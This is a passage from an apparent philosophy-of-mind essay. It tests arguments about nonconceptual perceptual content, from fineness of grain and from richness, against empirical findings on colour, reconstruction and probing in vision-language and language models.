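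For a vision-language model, step 1 becomes the claim that one of the model's states represents the chip as red27 and not just as red, and step 3 becomes the claim that the model has no concept of red27. Both claims are harder to establish for a model than for a person. The model's vectors for the two chips will almost always differ, but a difference between two vectors may not represent anything. And the model may have ways of thinking about red27 that don't show when it answers "red".

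### The two chips in numbers

Suppose the camera records the amounts of red, green and blue from 0 to 255, and records red27 as (180, 40, 45) and red29 as (186, 44, 47). The colours are about 1.5 units apart on the scale that Yue and colleagues used, so a person who saw them side by side could probably just tell them apart.

The learned step that turns a patch's pixel values *x* into its first vector is

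*z* = *Wx* + *b*

where *W* is a matrix and *b* an offset. The encoder then adds a code for the patch's position, as *Fine-Grained Zero-Shot Learning with Attribute-Centric Representations* (2025) explains. If the chips fill the same patch in two photographs, *b* and the position code are the same both times and cancel out:

*z*₂₉ − *z*₂₇ = *W*(*x*₂₉ − *x*₂₇)

On a plain patch every pixel changes by the same amounts (6, 4 and 2), so only the total weight on each colour matters. Take one number in *z*, and suppose that its weights add up to 0.04 for red, −0.02 for green and −0.02 for blue. It changes by

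6 × 0.04 − 4 × 0.02 − 2 × 0.02 = 0.12

A number that detects edges may not change at all, because its positive and negative weights can add up to zero for each colour.

The pixel scale allows 256³ = 16,777,216 plain colours. If the eleven basic colour words of English divided these equally, each would cover about 1.5 million. Models use more than eleven words, but not many more. Gomez-Villa and colleagues found that 21 terms shared by all the models made up 68 per cent of their answers to the 957 samples.

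Counting possible vectors does not strengthen the contrast. A layer that produces 1,000 numbers of 16 bits each has 2¹⁶⁰⁰⁰ possible outputs, or roughly 1 followed by 4,816 zeros, but an untrained network of the same design has just as many, and most of them never occur. At this first step, the output for a plain patch depends on only three values, so all the plain colours lie in a three-dimensional slice of the space, however long the vectors are.

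The distance between two vectors isn't much better as a measure of grain. If we multiply every activation in a layer by ten and divide the next layer's weights by ten, the network gives the same outputs, although the chips' activations are now ten times as far apart. Cosines have a similar weakness. If we add one large constant vector to every activation and adjust the next layer's *b* to cancel it, all the cosines move close to 1 and the outputs stay the same.

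### Thresholds without noise

As in Beck's explanation of Weber's law, people's thresholds come largely from noise. If the visual system's varying responses to two chips overlap, the person sometimes confuses them. Psychologists measure how well two stimuli can be separated with

*d*′ = |μ₂₇ − μ₂₉| / σ

where the μs are the average responses to the chips and σ is the spread of the responses. With *d*′ = 1, an observer who has to pick out the redder of two chips is right about 76 per cent of the time.

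A network that receives the same image file twice has no such noise, apart from tiny rounding differences on some hardware. So σ is zero, and *d*′ is infinite for any two shades whose vectors differ at all. By this measure, an encoder discriminates perfectly between red27 and red29 even if their vectors differ only in the last decimal place.

Photographs add noise, but often not much. If camera noise has a spread of 3 units in each pixel and is independent between pixels, the average over a patch of 196 pixels has a spread of only 0.2 units, while the chips differ by 6 units in red. Changes in lighting are a bigger problem because they affect all the pixels together, but even then the limit comes from the photographs, not the network.

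A network's grain therefore has to come from what later layers do with a difference. Suppose that later layers compare the two chips' vectors, which are a distance *d* apart, and answer "different" with probability

*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(5 − 50*d*))

At *d* = 0.12 the model answers "different" 73 per cent of the time, and at *d* = 0.06 only 12 per cent of the time. Its threshold, where it is equally likely to give either answer, is 0.10. If training had produced a weight of 5 instead of 50, the model would call the same two chips different about 1 per cent of the time. The encoder and its vectors would be the same.

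On this approach, one encoder can have several grains, because the layers used to answer "Are these the same shade?" may respond to a smaller difference than the layers used to select a colour word. Researchers can measure each grain by changing the shade in small steps and finding the smallest change that reliably alters the answer. They can also copy the patch vectors for one shade into the model's run on the other to check that the difference affects the answer through those vectors.

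Ehab and colleagues compared 50 encoders with human colour thresholds in a different way. For each of 18 reference colours, at four levels of saturation, they chose 250 shades that people can't distinguish from the reference and 250 that people can. They then took the 250 shades whose embeddings were nearest to the reference embedding and compared them with the 250 that people can't distinguish from it, dividing the number of shades in both sets by the number in either. The best encoder scored about 0.22, where 1 is a perfect match.

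Because the researchers always took exactly 250 shades, this test can show only whether encoders and humans treat the same directions of change as important, not how *large* a difference an encoder needs. The scores are also surprisingly low. A random choice of 250 from the 500 would share about 125 shades with the human set and score 125 / 375 ≈ 0.33. Either the encoders order nearby shades very differently from humans, or the published description leaves out part of the procedure. Either way, the scores don't show that encoders lose fine differences.

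### Shades in encoder activations

Encoders keep a good deal of graded colour information, and how much depends on their training. In *Beyond Color Geometry*, Igali and Shamoi (2026) gave eleven encoders 330 standard colour chips rendered as shaded spheres. Their human reference was a model, based on a survey of 2,496 people, in which a colour can belong partly to several of 86 categories, such as "red" and "dark red". They measured the distance between every pair of chips in each encoder and in the human model, then computed how well the two rankings of distances agreed. Some of that agreement only reflects ordinary colour distance, so they also computed how much agreement remained after allowing for it. Five of the encoders are listed below.

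| Encoder | What it learned from | Agreement with human categories | After allowing for colour distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAE-large | Rebuilding hidden parts of images | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| DINOv2-base | Images without labels | 0.58 | 0.25 |
| ViT-B | Image categories | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| CLIP-B | Images with captions | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| OpenCLIP-L | Images with captions | 0.44 | −0.03 |

In the caption-trained encoders, agreement started high and declined from layer to layer, but in the two MAE encoders it didn't fall towards the output. A plausible reason, which Igali and Shamoi also suggest, is that an encoder can't rebuild a missing patch without its colour but can usually match a caption without the exact shade. The encoders differ in other ways too, including their training data, so the link between training objective and agreement is only a correlation.

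The ranking also depends on the reference. *On Color Alignment in VAE Latent Spaces and Its Applications* (2026) summarises a study by Wickramanayaka and Oizumi, who compared 16 networks with people's similarity ratings for 93 colours and found fine-grained agreement only in CLIP models. Neither study provides much evidence about shades as close as red27 and red29. A set of 330 chips has 54,285 pairs, and most of them are about as different as red and green.

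Averaging the patch vectors seems to leave a rather coarse record of colour. In *Decoding Register Tokens Preserves Global Scene Details* (2026), a probe on the average patch vector accounted for 73.5 per cent of the variation in images' average pixel values. Its typical error was therefore about half the usual spread between images (√(1 − 0.735) ≈ 0.51), which is probably much more than the gap between the chips. A better probe might recover more, and the separate patch vectors may hold more. In *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis* (2025), simple transformations of the SigLIP2 encoder's features swapped colours in images rebuilt from those features, so this encoder apparently stores colour in an orderly way.

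There is also evidence that vision-language models use this information. Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, found a direction for each of six colours by averaging the activations for images of coloured shapes and subtracting the overall average. To change red to blue, they altered every image vector *h* in the language model:

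*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *v*_red) *v*_red + (*h* · *v*_red) *v*_blue

This removes whatever part of *h* points in the red direction and adds the same amount in the blue direction. After the change, Qwen2.5-VL described the red rose in a photograph as blue, so the model uses the difference between red and blue. Neighbouring hues had neighbouring vectors, and hues within one colour category were squeezed together, which could make the difference between two reds harder for later layers to use. A similar experiment with the chips would move the vectors by the small step from red27 to red29 and test whether the model still matches the chip to a red27 sample.

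### Naming colours and comparing them

Yue and colleagues asked eight models to choose the pair of patches with the larger colour difference, and all of them scored between 75 and 92 per cent. The same models did poorly when they had to name eight patches using the eleven basic colour words. Each model gave the expected name to only two or three patches in standard daylight. The expected names came from a formula rather than from people, so the formula may explain some of the mismatches. Still, the results fit step 1, which would lead us to expect a model to compare colours better than it names them.

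We can't assume that a model's comparisons are always finer than its words. When Claude Opus 4.7 was shown two versions of a colour chart, one with a colour cast, it named the cast correctly in all 24 trials but picked the correctly balanced chart in only 16.

Finer colour words can also be applied less consistently. Gomez-Villa and colleagues asked each model to name every sample 100 times. GLM4.1V mostly used common words, and 24 of its names were each given to at least one sample all 100 times. Qwen2.5 made finer distinctions, such as "light blue", but only two of its names were used this consistently. The models were also less accurate away from typical colours. They scored between 83 and 100 per cent on 111 typical chips, judged against human naming data, and between 64 and 83 per cent on all 330 chips, judged against computational models of naming.

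None of these tests measures a threshold. Measuring one would require showing a model pairs of chips between zero and four units apart, with half the pairs identical, and finding the smallest difference at which it answers correctly more often than chance.

### Colours in models that have never seen any

Language models that learned only from text have some colour structure too. In *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2026) gave models colour descriptions such as "dark green" in several languages. They then compared the similarities between the models' activations with similarities in CIELAB, a standard map of perceived colour. Agreement was only 0 to 0.2 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, and it was highest in the middle layers. But simple probes at those layers classified colours with 96.7 per cent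 accuracy. A model can evidently have good colour categories while its activations represent the shades within them poorly.

In *Geometry of Human Perceptual Domains Emerges Transiently in LLM Representations*, Singh and Chopra (2026) used colour codes instead of the names Loyola and colleagues used, in prompts such as "The description of the color given as #9B081A". The activations in the early-middle layers of Llama-3-8B formed a colour wheel much like the human one, which faded in later layers. The model could get part of the wheel from the digits, because the code specifies how much red, green and blue the colour contains.

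The codes matter for step 3 of the argument because they give a language model a separate expression for each of the 16.8 million colours, and the model can combine any of them with "the chip" or "the door". For example, red27 is #B4282D and red29 is #BA2C2F. If a model that can reason with these codes has concepts at all, it arguably has a concept of red27. But having a code for a shade is different from recognising the shade. A person could learn that #B4282D is a dark red without knowing which of the two chips it describes. Evans's argument works best for concepts that the subject can apply by looking.

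### "That shade"

McDowell's reply to step 3 is that the observer can think "that shade" while she looks at the chip. This gives her what he calls "conceptual capacities that are exactly as fine-grained as necessary" (quoted in *Kelly and McDowell on Perceptual Content*).

McDowell adds that "that shade" expresses a concept only if the observer can keep the shade in mind for at least a short time after the sample has gone. Otherwise her supposed thought is so close to what makes it true that it hardly counts as a thought. Kelly (2001), in *Demonstrative Concepts and Experience*, calls this the *re-identification condition*, under which a person has a demonstrative concept of a shade only if she can consistently recognise the shade when she meets it again.

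Kelly isn't sure that McDowell's reason for the condition is good, and supports the condition with a case of his own. In it, a person can always tell a triangle from a square when both are in view. When he is shown the triangle again ten times, he says five times that it is the shape he saw on the left and five times that it isn't. Kelly thinks we would have to conclude that this person has no concept of "that shape".

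Kelly then uses the condition to argue against McDowell. We can easily imagine someone who sees the difference between two greens side by side but, when later shown just one of them, can't tell which it is. She saw two shades, but by McDowell's condition she had no demonstrative concept of either. People do seem to remember shades less precisely than they discriminate them, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Raffman (1995) for the evidence.

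One response is to give up the condition. Chuard (2006) argues in *Demonstrative concepts without reidentification* that no version of it is necessary. The person who dropped the chips can still think "that shade would have suited the hall". But McDowell wants to distinguish having a shade itself in mind from thinking of it only as the shade one saw at a certain time, and that difference is harder to explain without the condition.

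Kelly finds another reply harder to answer, which is that the observer may have a single experience of *that difference* between the two shades rather than a separate experience of each. Researchers could test this possibility in a network. The layers that compute the answer to "Are these the same?" might receive only the difference between the two chips' vectors. If so, moving both vectors by the same small amount would leave every answer unchanged, including answers about which of several other samples matches the first chip.

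Heck's priority objection, which doesn't depend on memory, is that the observer can think "that shade" because she sees the shade, so the concept can't already be part of what she sees. Brewer replies that this would follow if the explanation were causal, but he takes it to be constitutive. On his view, seeing the shade consists in being in a state whose content includes the concept "that shade", so neither the seeing nor the concept comes first.

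In a vision-language model, the order of events favours Heck. The encoder finishes first, and the words "that shade" refer to red27 rather than red29 only because of what the encoder's vectors contributed. Brewer could say that the relevant perception is a later state that includes both the vectors and the words. But that answer does not cover the encoder's own states, for which the fineness argument is most plausible.

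### Can a model re-identify a shade?

A language model keeps the vectors it has computed for an image and can attend to them for as long as the image remains in its context. Suppose it is given a photograph of red27, generates a page of text about something else, and is then asked whether a second photograph shows the same colour. It can compare the new patch vectors directly with the old ones.

This may only appear to meet Kelly's re-identification condition, which requires an interval without the experience. The first chip is no longer in front of the camera, but the stored vectors don't fade, and nothing that comes later alters them. The model therefore seems closer to someone who has left the first chip on the table than to someone who remembers it. If the stored vectors are the model's perception of the chip, there has been no interval without the experience.

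Researchers could separate the possibilities by controlling what the model can attend to when the second chip arrives.

| What remains available from the first chip | What success would show |
|---|---|
| Its patch vectors and the later text | The model can compare a new sample with a stored one |
| Only the vectors for the later words, such as "I'll call that shade Brick" | Those vectors took over the shade, so the model no longer needs the sample |
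| Only the words, in a new conversation | The words describe the shade precisely enough, as a colour code might |

The second row comes closest to what McDowell has in mind. If the model succeeded there, it could use "Brick" to think about the shade without the original sample, at least for a while.

The photographs have to vary in lighting and noise, because otherwise the model could succeed by checking whether two vectors are identical. If researchers always take the model's most probable answer, it will give the same answer all ten times it is shown exactly the same picture, so it could never split five to five like the man in Kelly's example. Ten trials are also too few, because a model that is right 75 per cent of the time will get five or fewer out of ten right about 8 per cent of the time.

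Even complete success would refute only step 3 for that model. It would not refute the state view, because the encoder would have computed the same vectors if the model had lacked the concept.

### Points and regions

Another proposal describes the content of colour experience geometrically. In *Rational relations between perception and belief*, Brössel represents an object's apparent colour as a point ⟨*x*, *y*, *z*⟩ in a space whose dimensions are hue, brightness and saturation, where similar-looking shades are close together. Following Peter Gärdenfors, he treats a colour concept as corresponding, at least in part, to a region of this space. The most typical examples of red lie near the centre of the region for red, and learning the word means learning where the region's borders are.

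This gives a simple account of how seeing a shade can support a belief about colour:

Pr(the chip is red | the chip's colour is ⟨*x*, *y*, *z*⟩) = 1 if the point is in the region for red, and 0 if it isn't

The points for red27 and red29 are in the region, so each supports the belief that the chip is red. The observer needs a concept to have the region, but not to have either point.

A network that names colours also divides a space into regions. With the simple classifier described earlier, which gives each word a score *w*(*c*) · *e* + *b*(*c*), the region for "red" contains all the embeddings for which "red" scores highest. This region has no dents or holes. If "red" scores higher than "orange" at two points, it also does so at every point on the line between them, because the difference between their scores changes at a constant rate along the line and is positive at both ends. The activation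 space differs from Brössel's space in what its distances measure. His distances measure how similar colours look to a person, whereas the distances in the table of encoders depended heavily on training.

It is not yet clear whether the proposal supports the content view. So far, the difference between a point and a region is one of size rather than kind, because a point is a region with only one member. A colour scientist's belief that the chip is exactly red27 would have such a region.

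Brössel sees a related difficulty, since "the chip's colour is ⟨*x*, *y*, *z*⟩" looks like an ordinary proposition. He responds by restricting what a colour experience can represent. It can't represent that a chip is *not* a certain shade, and it can't join the colours of two chips with *and* or *or*. These restrictions, not the points, separate perception from belief. The ban on "not" and "or" resembles Heck's claim about maps. The ban on "and" is odd, because an observer who looks at both chips seems to see both shades at once. Brössel adopts all these restrictions to mark the content as nonconceptual, so they can't also be evidence that it is.

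### An encoder with a finite codebook

If fineness made content nonconceptual, a coarse encoder should have more conceptual content than a fine one. Encoders that use a *codebook*, a fixed list of perhaps 8,192 vectors, are a good test case. They replace each continuous patch vector *z* with the entry *c*ₖ that minimizes |*z* − *c*ₖ|, so they pass on only vectors from the list.

The entries might differ only in the number that changed by 0.12 between the chips, with values of 0, 0.5, 1 and so on. If red27 gives 0.58 and red29 gives 0.70, both become 0.5. The difference is then lost, so no probe can find it and no later layer can use it. If the chips gave 0.70 and 0.82 instead, they would become 0.5 and 1, and the encoder would separate them although they are no further apart than before. Colour words also separate some pairs of shades but not others that are equally far apart.

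An encoder like this could be as coarse as a person's vocabulary, or coarser, and the fineness argument wouldn't apply to it. But that wouldn't make its states any more conceptual. One entry might stand for both red plastic in bright light and brick in shadow, a grouping that no word names. The encoder would still work without the language model, which is the main reason for accepting the state view of encoders. A codebook with eleven entries, one for each basic colour word, would be exactly as fine-grained as those words, but the encoder would still have no thoughts in which to use them.

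Fineness and concepts can come apart in the other direction too, as the colour codes show.

| | Fine | Coarse |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual content | The belief that the chip is #B4282D | The belief that the chip is red |
| No concepts needed | A continuous patch vector that represents red27 | A codebook entry that represents a broad range of reds |

The same codebook entry can appear anywhere in the grid and next to any other, which a conceptualist might cite as one way in which entries behave like concepts. But the same is true of the tiles in a mosaic, and nobody would say that a mosaic represents its subject by means of concepts. Better evidence would be a part of the entry that stands for its colour alone and that the language model uses both for this chip and for things that aren't in the picture. Researchers could look for such a part in a continuous vector in the same way.

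## Richness: what embeddings retain and what models use

The observer who looks at the two chips also sees the table, a mug, and where everything stands. Even if she had a concept for every shade and shape in view, she could hardly think about all of them at once. The argument from richness starts from this observation. Richness is how many items and properties a state represents at the same time, whereas fineness of grain is how small a difference it can represent.

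Fineness and richness can occur separately. A colour meter held against the red27 chip gives one reading to several decimal places, which is fine but not rich. An encoder that assigned one of eleven basic colours to each of 4,096 patches would be rich but coarse. These terms are not standard, and Heck uses "richness" for the argument from shades of colour, which is about fineness.

For the observer, the argument from richness goes like this:

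1. One state of hers represents many items and properties at once.
2. She conceptualises only a few of them at that moment.
3. So the state represents things that she isn't conceptualising.
4. If a state represents things that its subject isn't conceptualising, its content is of a different kind from a thought's.
5. So her perception has a different kind of content from a thought.

Step 2 could mean either that she lacks concepts for the rest of the scene or that she has them but isn't using them just then. If she lacks them, step 3 gives the state view in its usual form. If she has them but isn't using them, step 3 gives only Schmidt's version, on which a state is nonconceptual if being in it doesn't involve exercising the relevant concepts.

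### Sperling's letters

The best-known evidence about people is George Sperling's 1960 experiment, which Toribio describes. Participants saw a grid of letters and numerals, three rows of four, for 50 milliseconds. They insisted that they could see all or almost all of the characters, but they could usually name no more than four. Sperling then added a tone just after the grid disappeared, high for the top row, medium for the middle and low for the bottom. Participants could now name all or almost all of the characters in the row the tone indicated.

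Participants didn't know in advance which row they would have to report, so they must still have had information about every row when the tone sounded. If someone can name three of the four characters in any row, a fair estimate is that 3 × 3 = 9 of the twelve were available to her, over twice as many as she can name without a tone. Fodor's explanation is that the early visual state is iconic and doesn't single out the characters as separate items. Short-term memory then limits how many of them she can conceptualise.

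Ian Phillips has questioned whether the experiment shows that people *experienced* all twelve characters in detail. Later events can change how people perceive earlier ones, so the tone may have influenced what they saw in the grid.

Even on Fodor's reading, Sperling's experiment supports only one sense of step 2. The subjects had concepts of every letter and numeral in the grid but couldn't apply them all in time. The experiment is therefore evidence for Schmidt's version of the state view. Supporting the version about possessing concepts would require a grid of shapes that people can see but have no concepts for.

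### Rebuilding texts and pictures

For networks, the usual evidence of richness is that researchers can reconstruct the input from the activations. Morris and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, did this for text embeddings. Their system generates a text, computes its embedding, compares that with the target embedding, and revises the text. After many rounds it recovered 92 per cent of texts of 32 tokens (words or word-pieces) exactly, though it did worse on longer ones. It had to be trained separately for each encoder. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2025), in *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion*, removed that requirement, but their method mainly recovers the key information in a text, not its exact wording.

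An embedding has plenty of room for a short text. Choosing 32 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 takes about 480 bits, while 768 numbers of 16 bits each can hold 12,288. Decoding the embedding also produces a sentence. An embedding of "the chip is red and the mug is chipped" may carry far more information than a program that sorts messages by topic will ever use. But, as Speaks would point out, all of the surplus is the sort of thing a thought could contain.

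Reconstructing pictures is a better test of what embeddings retain. In *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders*, Zheng and colleagues (2025) froze several encoders and trained only a decoder to turn the patch vectors back into pictures. They then compared the statistics of the rebuilt pictures with those of the originals, with a score of 0 meaning a perfect match. MAE scored 0.16, DINOv2 0.49 and SigLIP2 0.53. A widely used image compressor, designed to allow such reconstruction, scored 0.62. The DINOv2 and SigLIP2 results are surprising because neither encoder was trained to reconstruct pictures.

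This is less surprising given that these encoders output as many numbers as they take in. A picture of 256 by 256 pixels consists of 256 × 256 × 3 = 196,608 numbers, and the encoders turn it into 256 vectors of 768 numbers each, or 196,608 in total. The score is also weak evidence about any particular detail. Training rewarded the decoder partly for producing pictures that look real, so it may have filled in a plausible carpet where the encoder had lost the actual one. To find out whether the difference between red27 and red29 survives, one would have to reconstruct photographs of both chips from their embeddings and measure the colours.

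Training can lead encoders to discard some information. Part of DINOv2's training rewards it for giving similar summary vectors to copies of a picture that have different crops and altered colours. A summary vector could omit the picture's overall tint without doing worse on that task. But DINOv2 is also trained to predict the vectors of hidden patches, which rewards keeping local detail. This may be why its patch vectors together permit a good reconstruction. In the probing study described earlier, though, a single vector made by averaging the patches kept only a rather coarse record of colour.

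### A proof that nothing is lost

For language models there is a much more general result. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that two different texts almost surely give different activations at the last token, which is the vector the model uses to predict the next word. Take two texts *s* and *s*′ and measure how far apart their last vectors *r* are when the model's weights are θ:

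*h*(θ) = |*r*(*s*; θ) − *r*(*s*′; θ)|²

The texts collide when *h*(θ) = 0. The models' components are smooth enough to make *h* analytic, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set so thin that randomly chosen weights have no chance of landing on it. (If there are two weights and *h* = (θ₁ − θ₂)², for example, the collisions lie on the line θ₁ = θ₂.) One setting of the weights at which the two vectors differ is enough to rule out that *h* is zero everywhere, and Nikolaou and colleagues show how to construct one for any pair of texts. They also prove that training by gradient descent can't move randomly chosen weights onto the thin set.

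They then looked for collisions among 100,000 real texts, which form about five billion pairs, and found none in any model. In the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the closest two vectors were 0.62 apart. Their algorithm SipIt also recovers the text. It tries possible first tokens until one produces the observed activation, keeps that token, and moves to the next position. On 100 texts of 20 tokens each, it recovered every token from GPT-2's activations, in 28 seconds on average. But it needs the activations at every position in a layer. Recovering a text efficiently from the last vector alone is still an open problem.

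The theorem treats activations as real numbers with unlimited precision, but real models store them in a limited number of bits. A vector in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers, so at 16 bits each it can take at most 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ values. A token from its vocabulary takes about 17 bits, so there are more possible texts of 4,000 tokens than possible vectors, and some texts must share a vector. This hardly matters in practice, since nearly all of those texts are gibberish that nobody will ever enter.

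The more important point for the argument from richness is that the theorem holds before training starts. A language model with random weights also gives different texts different activations, and it represents nothing. Whatever makes a trained model's states representations, it can't be that the input is recoverable from them. (Nikolaou and colleagues leave it open whether their result extends to vision transformers.)

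### What one vector can retrieve

A vector can contain a whole text and still be of limited use to the system that reads it. Search engines often represent each document by one embedding and return the documents whose embeddings are most similar to the query's. Weller and colleagues (2025) showed in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* that the number of dimensions in the embeddings limits which sets of documents such a search can return.

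To see why, suppose that embeddings have two dimensions and that similarity is the cosine, so only their directions matter. Four documents point to 12, 3, 6 and 9 o'clock, and each search returns two. The two documents closest to any query are neighbours on the clock, so a search can return only four of the six pairs. No query returns the documents at 12 and 6, for example. With a third dimension, the documents can point to the corners of a tetrahedron, and a query aimed midway between any two corners returns those two.

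Weller and colleagues built a retrieval test from simple statements about what people like. Each question, such as "Who likes apples?", had two correct documents among 50,000. Even the best single-vector models found fewer than 20 per cent of the correct documents in their top 100 results. An old keyword method, which in effect has a dimension for every word, did almost perfectly.

Dimension can't fully explain those scores. When the researchers optimised the vectors directly, without text or an encoder, they estimated that 4,096 dimensions would be enough to return every pair from about 250 million documents. The trained encoders failed well below that limit and had trouble even with 46 documents. The mathematical limit also applies to how the vectors are compared, not to what they contain, so a system that read each embedding in a more complicated way might answer every question correctly.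 CLIP had a similar problem with captions. Its embeddings recorded which object had which colour, but cosine similarity didn't reflect this.

### Models that do worse than their encoders

In a vision-language model, the language model reads the image vectors and can miss much of the information in them. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) connected four frozen encoders to the language model Vicuna and tested each encoder in two ways on six visual tasks. In the matching tasks, the goal is to pick which of four lettered points in one picture corresponds to a marked point in another. The researchers either asked the full model or skipped the language model and chose the lettered point whose patch vector had the highest cosine similarity to that of the marked point. They also asked the full model the same questions with a blank picture. These are the results for DINOv2.

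| Task | Reading the encoder directly, % | Asking the full model, % | Full model with a blank picture, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching points on one scene in different light or from another angle | 81.9 | 17.0 | 25.1 |
| Matching parts of similar objects | 53.6 | 22.5 | 29.8 |
| Matching parts with the same function | 41.1 | 15.5 | 15.4 |
| Choosing the nearer of two objects | 88.7 | 65.3 | 59.7 |
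| Choosing the picture in the same art style | 67.5 | 53.0 | 44.6 |
| Finding the odd object out | 59.8 | 31.5 | 31.1 |

Guessing would give 25 per cent in the matching tasks, so on those the full model might as well not have had the picture.

The comparison favours the encoder because the researchers' procedure specifies which patches to compare and how, while the full model has to work this out from the question and find the letters in the picture. The high scores therefore reflect the encoder and that procedure together. Still, Fu and colleagues ruled out some simpler explanations. Adding trainable vectors to the prompt, which could have made the task clearer, helped only a little. The information mostly survived in the patch vectors as they passed through the language model. When the researchers retrained one component at a time, with the same number of adjustable weights, retraining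 the language model helped most on most tasks. In the matching tasks it then attended more to the marked points, so part of the original failure was probably due to too little attention to those points.

Some results for other models support the same conclusion. Liu et al. (2026), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, tested models from the LLaVA, Qwen, Gemma and InternVL families. Highlighting the parts of the picture that a model's deeper layers had picked out as evidence raised its accuracy without any training.

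The language model loses some of the visual information it receives, but it can also compensate for deficiencies in that information. In *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025) blocked some of the attention in CLIP-based models, so that the visual vectors took in less of their surroundings, and the language model largely made up for it. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) reports that information for separating the objects in a picture builds up over the first two-thirds of the language model's layers and then drops steeply. Later layers can't add information about the scene that the encoder's output lacked, except from what the model has already learned about such scenes. They can put the information they receive into a form that a simple method can read, and probes mostly measure whether information is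 in this form.

### Things without names

Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VLMs Need Words*, tested newer models and found that the gap depends on whether the model has a word for what it is shown. They compared object points that have a common name, such as a bicycle's pedal, with points that don't, such as the junction of the handlebars and the stem. They also compared celebrities' faces with invented faces, and familiar shapes with random squiggles. The results below are for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL. The second column gives the model's better score from either answering directly or reasoning in words first.

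| What the model had to match | Best score when asked, % | Comparing its internal vectors, % |
|---|---|---|
| Points with a name | 65.3 | 68.6 |
| Points without a name | 47.9 | 61.6 |
| Celebrities' faces | 85.2 | 92.8 |
| Invented faces | 65.7 | 74.1 |
| Familiar shapes | 99.9 | 100 |
| Squiggles | 57.1 | 86.1 |

The last column uses the language model's best-performing layer, so its figures are slightly high. The gap for unnamed things is smaller in the larger Qwen models (for squiggles it was 45 points in the smallest version), so it may be smaller still in much larger models.

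When this model reasoned in words about squiggles, its score fell from 57.1 to 37.7 per cent, apparently because it invented descriptions of the shapes and then compared the descriptions. The internal vectors for a star, a familiar shape, first became associated with words like "triangle" and "pointed", and some layers later with "star".

Shahgir and colleagues then closed most of the gap for the smallest Qwen model in two ways. In one, they taught it an arbitrary name for each squiggle, without training it to compare shapes across two pictures. Its score on the matching task rose from 29 per cent to between 63 and 86 per cent, depending on the kind of name. In the other, they trained it on the matching task itself, with 1,000 pairs of pictures and no names. It then scored 98.7 per cent on new squiggles of similar complexity, and between 63 and 99 per cent on mazes, which were not in its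 training data. But its internal vectors for different squiggles were less clearly associated with different words than after the training on names.

After the naming lessons, the model could match shapes by their labels, without using whatever else the vectors recorded about them. After the matching lessons, it used details of shapes it had never seen before and had no names for. It could also be wrong about these details, and training had selected its way of processing them because it led to right answers. This is fairly good evidence that the model represents the details, and it supports the state view much better than the reconstructions do. A conceptualist could reply that the model has a concept for each shape, which it might express as "that shape". But the model would have to acquire this concept from the picture it is matching, so Heck's objection about priority applies again.

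### What a language model can report

Sperling's subjects could report only a small part of what they had available. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), researchers at Anthropic looked for a similar division inside language models, mostly in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Using the method described earlier, they found a direction in activation space for each word the model might produce. Only about 25 of these directions are noticeably active at any point in a text. The researchers compare the active directions to a "global workspace", a term from neuroscience for the limited set of contents that many processes in the brain can use at once. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop global workspace theory, see several close similarities.

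The workspace is a small part of the activations. Only 6 to 7 per cent of the variance in the model's vector for a concept, such as a sport or a country, lay along the word directions. In one test, the model had to think of an item and then name it. Swapping only the part along the word directions for another item's put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent for swapping the rest of the vector.

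The 6 or 7 per cent is a share of variance, which measures how much the numbers vary, not how many things they represent. Much of the rest seems to concern grammar and bookkeeping. The model may therefore be able to report more than 6 or 7 per cent of what it represents.

Another experiment on the character-counting task is more relevant to richness. The model breaks its lines in about the right place, but no number words are active in the workspace. If the researchers replace any count in the forties in the workspace with one in the sixties, the line breaks don't move. If they ask how long a line is, number words appear there and the model answers "46". The same replacement then changes its answer to "65". The question works rather like Sperling's tone, because it makes reportable something the model already had available.

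This state also seems not to involve exercising a concept that its subject has. The model can think about the number 46, if it can think at all, but it apparently doesn't use that ability when it wraps a line. On Schmidt's version of the state view, the state that tracks line length may therefore be nonconceptual. On the version about possessing concepts, it isn't evidence either way, just as Sperling's letters weren't.

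After reading a list of unrelated words, the model had only about six of them active in the workspace, much as Sperling's subjects could name only about four characters. But a person loses the rest of the grid within a second, while the model can still attend to every earlier word. The method can also detect only what a single word or word-piece expresses, so it couldn't find red27 in the workspace even if the model could describe that shade perfectly in a sentence. The paper suggests that language models may favour words because words are all they produce, and predicts that models able to generate images might also develop a visual part of the workspace.

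### From a surplus to a kind of content

The reconstruction results can't establish step 1 of the argument for networks, because the same reasoning would apply to the photograph file, and nobody thinks the file represents a chip and a mug just because someone could print it. The file records its own pixels perfectly, so if being recoverable were enough for being represented, no later stage of the system could be a richer representation than the file.

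A surplus that a simple probe can read, like the one Fu and colleagues found, is more interesting than that. But if the full model never uses this information, it only carries the information and doesn't represent what the information is about, because representation requires use. Someone could drop that requirement and say that the model represents the matching points anyway. This would support the state view, because the model's concepts play no part in producing the encoder's vectors. But it would give no reason to accept step 4, because unused information has no effects from which we could tell what kind of content it is.

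A surplus that the model uses gets as far as step 3. Researchers could look for one by running Sperling's experiment on a vision-language model, with twelve unnamed squiggles in place of the letters. The model would see the grid and write a few neutral words, and then the researchers would cut off its attention to the picture's vectors. Just before or just after the cut, they would ask it to match the squiggles in one row. If the model could match any row when asked before the cut, but only a few squiggles when asked after, the picture's vectors had made far more available than the model took up unprompted. And nobody could say that the model already had a concept for each item, as one can with Sperling's letters.

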